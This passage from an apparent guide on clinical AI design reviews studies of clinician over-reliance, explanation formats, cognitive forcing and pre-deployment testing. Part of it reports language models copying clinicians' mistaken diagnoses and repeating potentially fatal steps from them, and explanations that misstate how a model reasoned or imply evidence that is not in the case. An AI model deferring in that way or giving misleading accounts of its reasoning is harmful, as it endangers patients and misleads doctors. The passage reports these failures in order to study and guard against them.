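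Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it, and often accept the AI's answer because checking doesn't seem worth the trouble. In a simplified form of this argument, a clinician gains from checking when:

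chance of error × chance that checking reveals it × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose 5% of predictions are wrong, a check reveals half of the errors, and each missed error creates 60 minutes of extra work for the clinician later. Before subtracting the time it takes, a check saves 0.05 × 0.5 × 60, or 1.5 minutes, on average. If the clinician has to look through old scans and blood tests for 4 minutes, checking loses time on average, and they will probably skip it. If the interface shows the decisive result beside the prediction, so that the check takes 30 seconds, the clinician saves a minute on average and has a reason to check.

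An explanation can therefore help by making a check faster or more likely to catch errors. In this example, catching more errors is not enough, because even a 4-minute check that caught every error would save only 3 minutes.

The gain also depends on the chance of error. If the clinician knows from a low confidence score that a prediction has a 20% chance of being wrong, the gain rises to 6 minutes and even the 4-minute check is worthwhile. But if developers improve the model until only 1% of its predictions are wrong, the gain falls to 18 seconds and the 30-second check is no longer worthwhile.

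An explanation can lead doctors to check a model's output less often even when the model is no more accurate. If a fluent paragraph convinces a doctor that the chance of error is 1% when it is really 5%, the doctor will skip a check that was worth making. This may be one reason explanations sometimes increase over-reliance.

Clinicians don't do this calculation, and the 60 minutes covers only the clinician's time. If the harm to the patient were equivalent to 600 minutes, a check would be worth 15 minutes and skipping it would be a bad decision. Developers may also overestimate how often a check reveals an error, because people can look at contrary evidence without acting on it, as many students did in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment.

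### Testing the argument with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their argument in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could see the mistake.

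| What the researchers changed | Effect on acceptance of wrong suggestions |
|---|---|
| Size of the maze | Highlighting the route reduced acceptance in the largest mazes but not in small or medium ones |
| Format of the route | Written directions ("left, up, right") led to more acceptance than a highlighted route, and about as much as no explanation |
| Visibility of the mistake | Acceptance fell to zero when the route turned blue after crossing a wall |
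| Payment for a correct answer | Acceptance was lower at 50 cents than at 1 cent |

These results fit the argument. People could solve a small maze about as easily as they could check the route, so the explanation saved them little effort. The written directions contained the same information as the highlighted route, but people had to trace them through the maze one step at a time. In the last experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

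The zero in the third row comes from an exploratory test in which only 15 people saw the blue route, so it doesn't prove that a design can eliminate over-reliance. A maze is also much easier to check than a diagnosis, because anyone can see that a route through a wall is wrong. When a system highlights part of a lung, a doctor needs training to judge whether the shadow there is pneumonia, and even experts may disagree.

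Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) looked for the same pattern in 29 tasks from earlier experiments. For each task, they noted whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and whether people working with the AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone. People working with the AI did better than both in all five tasks where the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, they also did better than both when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

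This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they could have known the results at the time. None of the five successes involved medicine. They included trivia questions, questions about Wikipedia articles and the mazes. The test is also demanding, because an explanation could reduce over-reliance and still leave the person and AI together less accurate than a very good AI alone.

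Fok and Weld give two reasons why explanations rarely reveal an error. First, the AI can have a believable reason for a wrong answer. It might correctly point out a shadow on an X-ray but call it pneumonia when the cause is fluid from heart failure. Second, the AI can be right for a bad reason. A doctor who sees the bad reason may then reject a correct diagnosis. Even a doctor who doesn't reject it still has to diagnose the patient from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

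### Heat maps on a biased model

Between April 2022 and January 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested heat maps in a randomised trial with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states (*JAMA*, 2023). The clinicians considered the same three causes of acute respiratory failure as in the team's later study of selective prediction. They first judged two written cases without AI predictions, then six with them. Three predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

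One of the biased models rated any patient aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a heat map highlighting the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae of a patient who did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it.

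| Change from the 73.0% accuracy without AI | Predictions only | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Heat maps recovered about 2.3 points of the accuracy clinicians lost with the biased model, but this improvement was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have been less accurate with the biased model than with no AI. Heat maps also seemed to add 1.5 points to clinicians' accuracy with the standard model, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

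A clinician who didn't know how to read the heat maps was unlikely to spot the model's error from them. This was probably a bigger obstacle than the time needed to check, since a glance at a map takes seconds. The clinician had to know that the colours mark what the model used, not where the disease is. They then had to notice that bones are irrelevant to pneumonia, conclude that the prediction was unreliable, and diagnose the patient without it. Jabbour similarly told the University of Michigan that clinicians need to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

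An explanation can highlight the right part of an image without helping clinicians notice that the diagnosis is wrong. In a 2024 experiment published in *Radiology*, 220 physicians read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Some saw boxes around the areas that supported the advice, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was correct, 92.8% of diagnoses were right with the boxes and 85.3% with the comparison image. When the advice was wrong, 23.6% and 26.1% were right, with no clear difference between the two.

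Physicians who saw boxes were also quicker to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. So the boxes may have made physicians more accurate when the advice was correct simply by making them more trusting. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either format was better or worse than no explanation.

Greater trust has some value when clinicians ignore good advice. Hildt describes a randomised trial in which a system listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. The system was better than the dispatchers at recognising cardiac arrests, but its alerts did not significantly increase the number dispatchers identified, apparently because they tended to disregard the alerts. They may have done so partly because the alerts came with no explanation, although frequent false alarms could also account for it. An explanation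 that increases trust could help in a case like this, but would be dangerous in a system whose users already accept too much of its advice.

Reviews of the wider literature also find mixed results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes one study in which clinicians with explanations did better overall at following correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. It also reports over-reliance in other studies, particularly when clinicians found the explanations very reassuring or were short of time. Another scoping review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found that whether the AI was correct and clinicians' existing attitudes to it had more consistent effects than explanations did.

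### Step-by-step text and ranked diagnoses

An explanation in prose gives a doctor more to check than a heat map, because it makes specific claims about the patient. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested three formats for AI advice with 101 US radiologists in late 2025. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 written cases, which included CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model.

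The standard output named one diagnosis, usually with a brief reason. The ranked format listed five possible diagnoses and gave a short argument about each. The step-by-step format explained the reasoning towards a single diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

| | Standard output | Ranked alternatives | Step-by-step text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
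| GPT-4's diagnosis was correct | 75% of cases | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |
| Radiologists followed a correct diagnosis with a correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |

Only the step-by-step group was significantly more accurate than the group without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). It was also 7.2 points more accurate than the standard-output group and 9.7 points more accurate than the ranked-list group. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

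The table supports this conclusion when the long reasoning is compared with the ranked list, but not when it is compared with the standard output. Radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often with the long reasoning (30.4%) and the brief standard output (30.6%). If the long reasoning had helped them find errors, its rate should have been lower.

Part of the benefit probably came from GPT-4 itself, which got 16 of the 20 cases right when the researchers asked it to reason step by step and 15 with the standard output. Since radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time, that one extra case could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points. This still helps a developer who wants the best overall accuracy, but it comes from the model's more accurate answers, not from radiologists checking them better.

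A regression that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct still favoured the step-by-step text. But the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were equally correct or equally wrong. Accuracy there was 94.0% with step-by-step text, 95.8% with ranked alternatives and 89.6% with the standard output. Such high accuracy means that nearly all these cases had correct advice, so the comparison doesn't establish which format best helps clinicians catch errors.

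### Why the ranked list misled radiologists

The 80% figure for ranked alternatives is alarming, because doctors list possible diagnoses precisely to avoid settling on one too soon. GPT-4's example answers show how such a list can mislead. A 59-year-old woman had a painful mass behind an eye that had been blind for years, along with tumours in her liver and spine. She had a melanoma that had started in the eye, but GPT-4 left melanoma off its list. It ranked a different kind of spreading cancer first, followed by lymphoma, an inflammatory disease, sarcoma and sarcoidosis, and gave reasons for ranking each of the others lower.

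Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses makes people feel that they have considered everything, so they stop looking for other possibilities. Because the list includes arguments against each alternative, doctors may also feel that they don't need to check the alternatives themselves. But a missing diagnosis can't explain every failure, because in three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first choice was wrong, the correct diagnosis was second on the list.

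The exact size of the gap is uncertain. GPT-4 was wrong in five cases with the standard output, seven with the ranked list and four with the step-by-step text, and not all of these were the same cases. Some wrong diagnoses are more tempting than others, even without AI. The radiologists gave only one answer per case, so the 80% also includes mistakes they would have made alone. Each group had 23 to 30 radiologists, and differences in their skill could also have affected the results.

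To isolate the effect of the explanation's format, researchers would need to test every format on the same set of diagnoses, some right and some wrong. A radiologist would see a diagnosis such as "metastatic carcinoma" with no explanation, with a list or with step-by-step reasoning, and any difference in how often radiologists accepted it would come from the format.

### Why the two trials reached different conclusions

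Jabbour and colleagues concluded that explanations did not protect clinicians from a bad model's errors, while Spitzer and colleagues concluded that the right explanation helps physicians override errors. The results disagree less than these conclusions suggest, because the 12.2-point gain was measured against working without AI and so includes the benefit of GPT-4's correct diagnoses. Jabbour and colleagues showed both groups the same predictions but gave only one group heat maps, which is a much better test of the explanation itself. The closest equivalent in the radiology experiment compared step-by-step text with the standard output, and clinicians who saw the step-by-step text were no better at rejecting wrong advice.

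Other differences could still matter. A doctor can compare the claims in a written explanation with the patient's history, whereas a heat map only shows a location. The radiologists averaged more than 13 years of medical experience and were working in their own specialty. The hospital clinicians had a median age of 34 and had to interpret X-rays along with the rest of the case. The biased models also made an unusual kind of mistake, since few clinicians would expect a system to diagnose pneumonia from a patient's bones.

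*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) directly compared written explanations with heat maps. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students trained to read chest X-rays but not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four formats: no explanation, a heat map, a written explanation, or both. The AI suggested one finding per X-ray and was right 70% of the time. The same image classifier made the suggestions in every format, which avoids the unequal accuracy in the GPT-4 experiment.

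Text explanations alone led to significant over-reliance. Adding a heat map reduced it, and the combination was the most useful format overall. The heat map may have helped because people could compare it with the text. If the text describes fluid at the base of the left lung and the heat map highlights the right shoulder, at least one of them must be wrong.

Three radiologists also rated how accurate each explanation was. Inaccurate explanations helped participants notice when the AI was wrong, but made them doubt it when it was right. Accurate explanations made them trust the AI more in both cases. An explanation can be largely accurate even when the diagnosis is wrong, for example if it correctly describes a shadow in the lung but gives the wrong cause. In one of the study's cases, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and its highly rated explanations led participants to agree.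 Developers who make explanations more accurate without improving the diagnoses could therefore make the AI's errors more convincing.

### When the text doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer

A written explanation often doesn't describe how the model reached its answer, though readers naturally assume it does. In Kayser and colleagues' system, the model chose a finding, then generated text to go with it. It had learned to write from sentences in real radiology reports, so it used the confident wording of a radiologist even when the finding was wrong. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge evidence that language models' explanations can be unfaithful, which limits their use for checking how a model reasoned.

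A plausible explanation for a wrong diagnosis is dangerous because it can persuade a clinician. A senior doctor interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* said, "If it's a plausible explanation, then obviously I would have to rethink". Rethinking is sensible if the explanation comes from the patient's data. But if a model produces equally plausible explanations for right and wrong diagnoses, their plausibility is no evidence that the diagnosis is right. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, warns that heat maps, feature lists and written explanations can all make a system seem more interpretable than it is.

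Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether a person can verify the answer. People also reach conclusions by intuition and justify them afterwards, and these justifications can still be useful if others can check them. A complete list of a large model's numerical weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to a doctor. They accept that faithful explanations are valuable for other purposes, such as finding faults during development. If a developer sees from a heat map that a pneumonia model relies on bone density, they can fix the model before any clinician uses it.

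Their argument is persuasive as long as the text makes claims that a doctor can check. The step-by-step answer about the woman with melanoma includes a step called "Pathological Confirmation". The case description includes no laboratory result, only the fact that surgeons removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue for diagnosis. GPT-4's diagnosis was correct, but the heading implies that pathology had confirmed it. A radiologist could discover this by rereading the case, which is only a few lines long. In a hospital record with hundreds of entries, the same check could take several minutes, and a busy doctor might well skip it.

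Linking each claim to its source would make such a check much easier. If the explanation mentions a biopsy result, one click should open the report with the relevant sentence highlighted. If no report exists, the interface should display a notice beside the claim or omit the claim. The developer should build these links by searching the record, since a language model that generates a false result can also generate a false reference to it.

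Links alone could still mislead doctors if they point only to evidence that supports the diagnosis. Fok and Weld describe a system that instead presents evidence for and against several options without recommending one. For the pneumonia system, that might mean showing the shadow on the X-ray beside the normal temperature and white cell count, which are evidence against an infection. This approach takes more effort from the doctor than a single answer does, and the ranked list shows that arguments about several diagnoses can backfire. Developers would therefore need to test it with wrong predictions before relying on it.

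## Should clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the AI's?

An AI's explanation usually appears with its prediction, so the doctor already knows the AI's conclusion when reading it. A developer can instead have the doctor record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In several experiments, people who did this accepted wrong advice less often, but they also tended to accept correct advice less often. A language model given the doctor's diagnosis first may simply repeat it.

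### Anchoring and cognitive forcing

The main argument for having doctors record their judgement first is that people anchor on what they see first, as the pathologists did with the AI's estimates in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment. Anchoring could affect diagnoses too. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" before looking at the X-ray starts by checking whether the image fits pneumonia, and may never consider other diagnoses.

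Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) give another reason in *To Trust or to Think*. They argue that people rarely analyse each recommendation, but instead form a general impression of how good the AI is and follow its advice on that basis, which takes much less effort.

Cognitive forcing interrupts this habit with a step that requires thought. The idea comes from medicine, where the emergency physician Pat Croskerry wrote in 2003 about using such steps to counter doctors' own biases. A hospital might use a checklist, a pause before the final diagnosis, or a request to rule out one alternative. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that such steps improve diagnosis more than courses on bias do.

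Clinical AI can use cognitive forcing in several ways:

| Design | What the doctor does | Why it might help | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement first | Records a diagnosis, then sees the AI's and can revise | The doctor has an answer to compare with the AI's | The doctor may defend the original answer |
| Delayed display | Waits, for example 30 seconds, for the AI's answer | The doctor may form a hypothesis while waiting | The doctor may just wait |
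| Advice on request | Clicks a button to see the AI's answer | The doctor reads it with a question in mind | Some will always click, and some who need help won't |
| Prompt at disagreement | Responds to a message when the two diagnoses differ | It draws attention to cases where somebody is wrong | No message appears when both make the same mistake |

### The original experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing designs with 199 people recruited online: judgement first, delayed display and advice on request. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, some used one of the forcing designs, and some had no AI.

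| Identified the right ingredient | No AI | AI shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Questions where the AI was right (calculated from the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Cognitive forcing reduced acceptance of the AI's wrong choice from 64% to 48%. This is a large effect, but when the AI was wrong, people who used a forcing design still did much worse than people without AI.

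The forcing designs raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, which alone would have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points. Overall accuracy rose by only 1 point, so people must have done about 5 points worse where the AI was right. At those rates, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time (5 ÷ (19 + 5)). The 5-point loss is a rough estimate from rounded averages, but it suggests that part of the benefit came from people trusting the AI less in general.

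Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate display (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). Their ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system were slightly lower, though not significantly. Across all the AI designs, people tended to perform best when the AI was wrong if they were using the designs they liked and trusted least. A developer who chooses an interface based on users' preferences could therefore pick the one that misleads them most.

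Forcing also seemed to help participants who said they enjoy demanding mental work more than it helped the rest. Their acceptance of the wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. The group that benefited more was also the one whose trust in the system and wish to use it fell significantly.

The experiment found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so it gives developers no basis for choosing among them. Its participants were laypeople, and their task concerned meals. Later results have been less consistent. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The designs were particularly ineffective for participants who don't enjoy demanding mental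 work.

### Tests with clinicians

Clinicians may react differently because they have their own routines and more confidence in their own judgement. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. A working AI system gave a probability for each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw its output immediately. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first and could revise them after seeing the output.

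| | AI shown at once | Judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The two accuracy rows cover only the findings on which experts usually agree, because their correct answers are more certain. The pattern resembles the one in the meal experiment, but the effects are smaller, and they are uncertain because there were so few radiologists. If these estimates are taken at face value, recording a judgement first would improve average accuracy only with an AI that is wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was right on 94% of all findings, and the group that saw its output immediately was slightly more accurate overall (91% compared with 90%).

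Radiologists who recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's almost never changed it. They revised 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and only 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. Recording their judgement first protected them from wrong advice largely because they ignored most advice. Fogliato and colleagues suggest they did so because reopening a finished analysis takes effort and people generally dislike reversing a decision.

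The order also mattered least for the most serious findings. Radiologists reported AI-flagged findings that needed immediate care 67% of the time if they saw the flag immediately and 65% if they saw it later. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Radiologists may have looked harder at the dangerous findings regardless of the AI's output, in which case requiring them to record their own judgement first would add little.

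Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025), in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, found more support for judgement first when they had physicians think aloud while diagnosing cases. Physicians who received AI advice after making an initial diagnosis were the most accurate, followed by those who saw the advice with the case and then those without AI. The physicians who diagnosed first were also better at telling correct advice from wrong advice than those who saw it with the case, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted their initial diagnosis.

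This is appropriate reliance, not just general distrust. Yin and colleagues attribute it to physicians studying the case more thoroughly and engaging more with the AI's reasoning. The veterinary radiologists saw no reasoning from the AI, only a flag and a percentage for each of 33 findings, which may explain why they rarely reconsidered. Thinking aloud may also have made the physicians more careful than they would be on a ward.

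### A trial of both orders with a language model

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, 2026) compared the two orders using a version of GPT-4 customised with detailed instructions rather than retraining. The model first had to analyse the case independently, then produce a table that combined its diagnoses with the doctor's, showed where they agreed and included criticism of each diagnosis. Doctors could discuss the result with the model before giving their final answers.

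Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The 27 in the AI-first group consulted the model from the start. The 43 in the clinician-first group answered using conventional resources such as Google and PubMed, then consulted the model and could revise their answers. Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

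Physicians averaged 85% when they used AI first, 82% when they used it second and 75% with conventional resources. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that most affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

The 75% is the clinician-first group's score before they saw the AI's answers, not the score of a separate control group. Some of their improvement could therefore have come from thinking about the case a second time rather than from the AI's advice. They might also have made less effort at first because they knew help was coming, although physicians who used conventional resources in an earlier trial with the same cases had a similar median score of 74%.

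The trial can't show which order better protects physicians from wrong advice, because the researchers did not insert any errors into the AI's advice. The model averaged 87% on its own, so a physician who accepted all of its advice would have done very well. Everett and colleagues suspect that advice is more persuasive when it comes first. Greater persuasion would usually have raised scores in this trial, but it could lower them if the advice were wrong.

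There is some evidence that the AI's advice did harm in the clinician-first group. Scores for final diagnosis and next steps fell after the advice in 8% of cases, nearly always by one point out of four, and rose in 36%. The falls are not necessarily negative consultations, since a physician could lose a point by replacing a good next step with a weaker one. Harm in the two groups can't be compared, because physicians in the AI-first group never recorded what they thought without the AI.

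The clinician-first design was much more popular in this study than in the veterinary study. In both groups, about 95% of physicians said they would use the tool in their daily work. They had volunteered for a study of AI, so they probably already liked the idea, but the table comparing both sets of diagnoses may also have made going first feel worthwhile.

### When the AI anchors on the clinician

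The clinician-first group may also have benefited less because the model was copying their answers. Everett and colleagues noticed this in the transcripts and checked 58 cases, 29 from each group. When the clinician went first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When the AI went first, its list included all three diagnoses that a clinician had given for the same case in 3% of cases. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

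The model had explicit instructions to analyse the case before considering the physicians' answers. But the physicians had pasted the case and their answers into the same message, so the model's input already contained both when it began to write.

The sample was small and covered only two of the six cases, but a larger study found the same effect. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, to analyse data from the trial. When the model was given the clinician's diagnoses, at least three of its own matched them in 79.4% of simulations, compared with 8.3% when it was not.

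A second opinion is much less useful if it copies the first. Suppose a doctor is right in 75 of 100 cases. An independent AI gives the same diagnosis in 65 of those 75 cases and happens to make the same mistake as the doctor in 5 of the other 25. When the two agree, the doctor is right 93% of the time (65 of 70), and the AI disagrees with 20 of the doctor's 25 mistakes. Now suppose the AI is given the doctor's diagnosis first and switches to it in half the cases where it would have disagreed. The two now agree more often, but when they do, the doctor is right only 82% of the time (70 of 85), and the AI disagrees with just 10 of the mistakes.

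Lopez and colleagues tested how a clinician's mistaken list of diagnoses affects an AI model's own, using 61 published hospital cases and 21 configurations of eight models. They gave each model a clinician's list that left out the correct diagnosis. On average, models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often than they did without the list. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o but close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro, a later Google model. For GPT-5, it was 10.4 points without extra reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at the higher reasoning settings.

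The models also repeated dangerous steps from the mistaken clinician's plan. Expert reviewers had rated these steps by how much they could harm a patient. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal ones, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. A newer model therefore reduces the problem but doesn't necessarily remove it.

### Keeping the two opinions independent

The safest remedy is to generate the AI's opinion before it sees the clinician's. The software can enforce this without relying on the model to follow an instruction:

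1. When the doctor opens the case, the software sends the history and test results to the model and stores its answer out of sight.
2. The doctor records a diagnosis.
3. The interface shows the stored answer unchanged.
4. In a separate request, the software gives the model both answers and asks it to compare and criticise them.

A diagnosis can't influence the model if the model never receives it. The doctor also doesn't have to wait, because the model can run while the doctor reads the case. The main drawback is an extra request to the model.

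Patient records make it harder to keep the model's judgement independent. If a triage nurse has written "likely pneumonia" in the notes, that can bias the model's answer before the doctor has typed anything. A developer can leave provisional diagnoses out of the first request and send only observations, such as the temperature, the X-ray and what the patient said. Automatically separating diagnoses from observations will sometimes fail, so the developer should check how much the model's answers change when the notes contain a wrong diagnosis.

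One objection is that clinicians' opinions can also improve the AI's answer. When Lopez and colleagues gave models an expert's reasoning, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often. But the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis, so some of this gain came from copying, and a doctor who already has the right diagnosis gains little from seeing it again. The doctor's reasoning could still help with next steps, and the model can use it in the fourth step above, after the doctor has a record of the model's independent answer.

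That comparison step is still vulnerable to anchoring. Lopez and colleagues found that wrong arguments from a clinician over several messages could sway even models that were otherwise resistant. In the three models on which they tested it, telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered accuracy lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input. They also ran each model 20 times and kept only the harmful steps that it repeated in more than half of the runs, which cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. A product using this filter would need many more requests per case and might lose useful suggestions that the model makes only occasionally.

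### Prompts when the clinician and the AI disagree

Developers can add a prompt that appears when the clinician's opinion differs from the AI's. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested prompts about responsibility with 96 physicians on a Chinese online platform. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, adapted from the national licensing exam, before seeing advice and reasons from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Physicians could revise a diagnosis only if it differed from the model's.

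The researchers randomly assigned 24 physicians to each of four groups, which differed only in what they read about who was responsible for the diagnosis.

| Group | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control (no responsibility message) | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Responsibility prompts at disagreement | 71.7% | 0.040 |

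Prompting physicians when they disagreed with the AI raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points over the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7), or about one extra correct diagnosis in every eight cases. The prompted physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy better. Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no clear difference, so developers may be wrong to rely on a disclaimer to that effect.

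It is less clear whether the prompts helped physicians reject wrong advice. Physicians who saw the prompts both agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than the control group did. If GPT-5.2 was right on most of these exam cases, the whole gain could have come from accepting correct advice. That would still help patients, but the prompts would have reduced under-reliance on the AI, not automation bias.

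This explanation doesn't fit all the results. The equal-responsibility group and the group with prompts both agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than the control group, by similar amounts, yet the equal-responsibility group's accuracy was 22 points lower than that of the group with prompts. Physicians with prompts may have been more selective about which advice they accepted, or chance differences between small groups may have exaggerated the gap. Deciding between these explanations would require separate agreement rates for correct and wrong advice, but Liu and Wu report agreement only for all advice together.

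The trial also can't separate the effect of the prompts' timing from the effect of their content. A neutral message at the same moment, such as "Your diagnosis differs from the AI's. Which findings support each?", might work just as well without mentioning responsibility. Liu and Wu published their analysis plan before collecting data, but registered the study as a clinical trial only afterwards. A larger trial with seeded errors would be a better basis for a product decision.

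### Time and habituation

The time a forcing step adds depends on the task. Veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image whether they or the AI went first. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who went first took 57 seconds longer per case, which was not statistically significant. After the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and significant. An extra 92 seconds per patient would add about half an hour to a shift in which a doctor used the system on 20 patients.

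Doctors under that kind of pressure may start entering the first diagnosis that comes to mind just to reveal the AI's. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether this happens, but the veterinary study suggests that attitudes can change quickly. Over the first five images, its two groups differed by less than 10 percentage points in how often they found the AI useful. Over the last five, they differed by as much as 30 points, with the judgement-first group finding it useful less often.

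Prompts can also lose their effect when they appear too often, as medication warnings have. Liu and Wu acknowledge that alert fatigue could weaken their prompts, which physicians saw over only ten cases. Suppose a doctor is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, an AI is right on 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 26 of 100 cases, and the doctor will see a prompt each time. The AI will be right in 18 of those 26 cases. After a few weeks, the doctor may learn that the AI is usually right when a prompt appears and switch to its answer without checking, which is the habit the prompt was meant to prevent. In another 2 of the 100 cases, both will be wrong, and no prompt will appear because they agree.

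Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. For example, a developer could ask for the clinician's judgement first when a missed diagnosis would be especially dangerous, and show the AI's answer immediately for routine questions. Choosing cases by the AI's uncertainty alone would miss those where the AI is confident but wrong.

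The prompt should also make it equally easy to keep or change a diagnosis. Fogliato and colleagues propose that radiologists write down their reasons when they disagree with the AI on a critical finding. This would make them think, but disagreeing would then take more work than agreeing, and a tired doctor could accept the AI's answer to avoid it. Asking for a one-line reason whether or not the doctor changes the diagnosis would remove that incentive.

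## How can a design be tested with clinicians before deployment?

An interface change that helps people in one experiment can backfire in another. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 reliance experiments, and the interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. A developer therefore can't assume that a confidence display or a cognitive forcing step will work in a new product, and has to test it with the clinicians who will use it, including on cases where the AI is wrong.

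### A sequence of tests

Early tests should be cheap and put no patient at risk, because the design will probably change several times. Later tests come closer to real care, but they cost more, and the design is harder to change by then.

| Test | What the developer does | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Watches clinicians work without the new system | When clinicians make each decision, and with what information | How they will respond to the AI |
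| Usability test | Asks a few clinicians to try a prototype | Misread labels and confusing steps | Reliable rates of over-reliance |
| Vignette study with seeded errors | Gives clinicians written cases, some with wrong advice | How often clinicians accept wrong advice and reject correct advice | The pressures and consequences of real care |
| Simulation | Has clinicians use the working product with mock patients, interruptions and limited time | Whether clinicians still check the advice when they are busy | Behaviour when a real patient could come to harm |
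| Silent trial | Runs the system on live patient data and hides its output | The model's accuracy and how often it would raise an alert | How clinicians use the output |
| Small supervised live study | Lets a few clinicians use the system while others review their cases | Actual use, workarounds and near misses | Rare harms and slow changes |

The order of these tests is flexible. A silent trial can run while designers are still working on the interface, and starting it early provides real errors to use in the vignette study.

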